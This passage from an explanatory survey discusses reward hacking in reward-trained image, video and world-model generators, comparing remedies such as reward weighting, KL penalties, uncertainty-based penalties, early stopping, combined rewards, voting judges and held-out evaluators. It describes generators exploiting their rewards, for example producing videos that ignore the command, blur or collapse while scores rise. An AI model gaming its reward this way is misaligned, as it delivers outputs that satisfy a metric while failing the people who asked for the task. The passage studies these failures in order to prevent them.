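When a reward adds several scores together, their weights determine how much a gain in one offsets a loss in another. Suppose the command is to open a drawer. Video A shows the drawer opening and scores 1 for action following and 0.5 for picture quality. In video B the drawer stays shut, but the picture is better, so it scores 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.45. With weights of 0.2 for action following and 0.8 for picture quality, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.72. At those weights, a gain of 0.25 in picture quality offsets ignoring the command altogether. The ranking switches at an action weight of about 0.29, and there is no way to tell from the videos whether the weight should be above or below that value.

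Real scores can be just as sensitive to the choice of weights. Hong and colleagues evaluated their image generators with a benchmark that weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetic appeal at 0.1. The last column below swaps the weights for realism and aesthetic appeal.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Usual weights | Swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
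| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.396 | 0.391 |
| T2I-R1, a mix of four rewards | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.392 | 0.399 |

The generator trained with ArtifactReward, which penalizes visible faults, wins only under the usual weights. If the weighted total were the training reward, the choice of weights would decide whether training favoured realistic images or attractive ones.

### What tests of the remedies show

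The KL penalty did little in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At every penalty strength, true quality depended only on how far the language model had moved from the original, so adding the penalty was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In Minecraft, the penalty helped the smallest MineWorld model but held back a larger one.

He et al. argue that a uniform penalty is unnecessary for samples that the reward scores accurately. They apply it only to samples that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. If an image beats 95 per cent of its batch on the training reward but only 40 and 50 per cent on the others, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the others' average of 0.45, or 0.50. Penalizing about 10 per cent of the samples was enough to prevent reward hacking in their tests on image generators. The method can't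 flag an exploit that inflates the scores from all three models.

*CoRe* tested a different anchor, which continues ordinary training alongside the reward. Without it, videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. The anchor prevented that rapid collapse but did not prevent the loss of movement described above.

Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward, which keeps rising. Black and colleagues picked the last good version of each model by eye. *EasyTune* (2026), on generating human motion, recommends choosing the stopping point by performance on a validation set. In one of its examples, the prompt describes a person lifting a foot and setting it down, and an over-trained model may show the person lifting the foot repeatedly. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that stopping early avoids the collapse without addressing its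 causes. In the drawer example, the best stopping point would still leave some films that exploit the reward.

Combining rewards helps when they have different weaknesses. Hong and colleagues found that HPS and the object detector together gave steadier gains than either alone, but the images still had structural faults, which neither reward reliably penalizes. Adding ArtifactReward, built from about 200 labelled images, raised realism from 0.481 to 0.577 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.596 to 0.521. Similarly, in the video-editing work, a reward that responds to changes between frames kept motion near its original level. ArtifactReward and the frame-change reward both address faults that people had already noticed.

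Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges that each err 10 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority in 2.8 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10 per cent if they all make the same mistakes. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) used three vision-language models as voting judges, with 4 to 12 questions per scenario. People who checked the results largely agreed with the models, and the researchers found no clear evidence of reward hacking.

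Instead of adding weighted scores for picture quality and action following, a reward can require a minimum score for one of them. For example, a video's reward could be its picture-quality score if its action-following score is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. But if every video in a GRPO group falls below the threshold, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. Above the threshold, the reward doesn't encourage better action following. There is also little experimental evidence for using thresholds. Black and colleagues compared training only on images above a cut-off with weighting all images by their reward, and the two methods did about equally well. They used one reward at a time, so their test doesn't show whether a threshold stops a model from sacrificing one quality for another.

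An evaluator not used in training can reveal over-optimization but doesn't prevent it. Black and colleagues trained with ImageReward as the reward and checked the images with a separate aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", that score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. The size of the drop is uncertain because *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a bug in Black and colleagues' original aesthetic reward.

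An average over many outputs can also hide a growing fault. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies visual rewards for robot controllers, describes cases in which overall task success rises while one type of failure becomes more common. The simulator's record of each attempt revealed the increase. The equivalent for a world model would be to count frozen scenes, vanished objects and ignored commands separately, using measurements that were never used as rewards in training.
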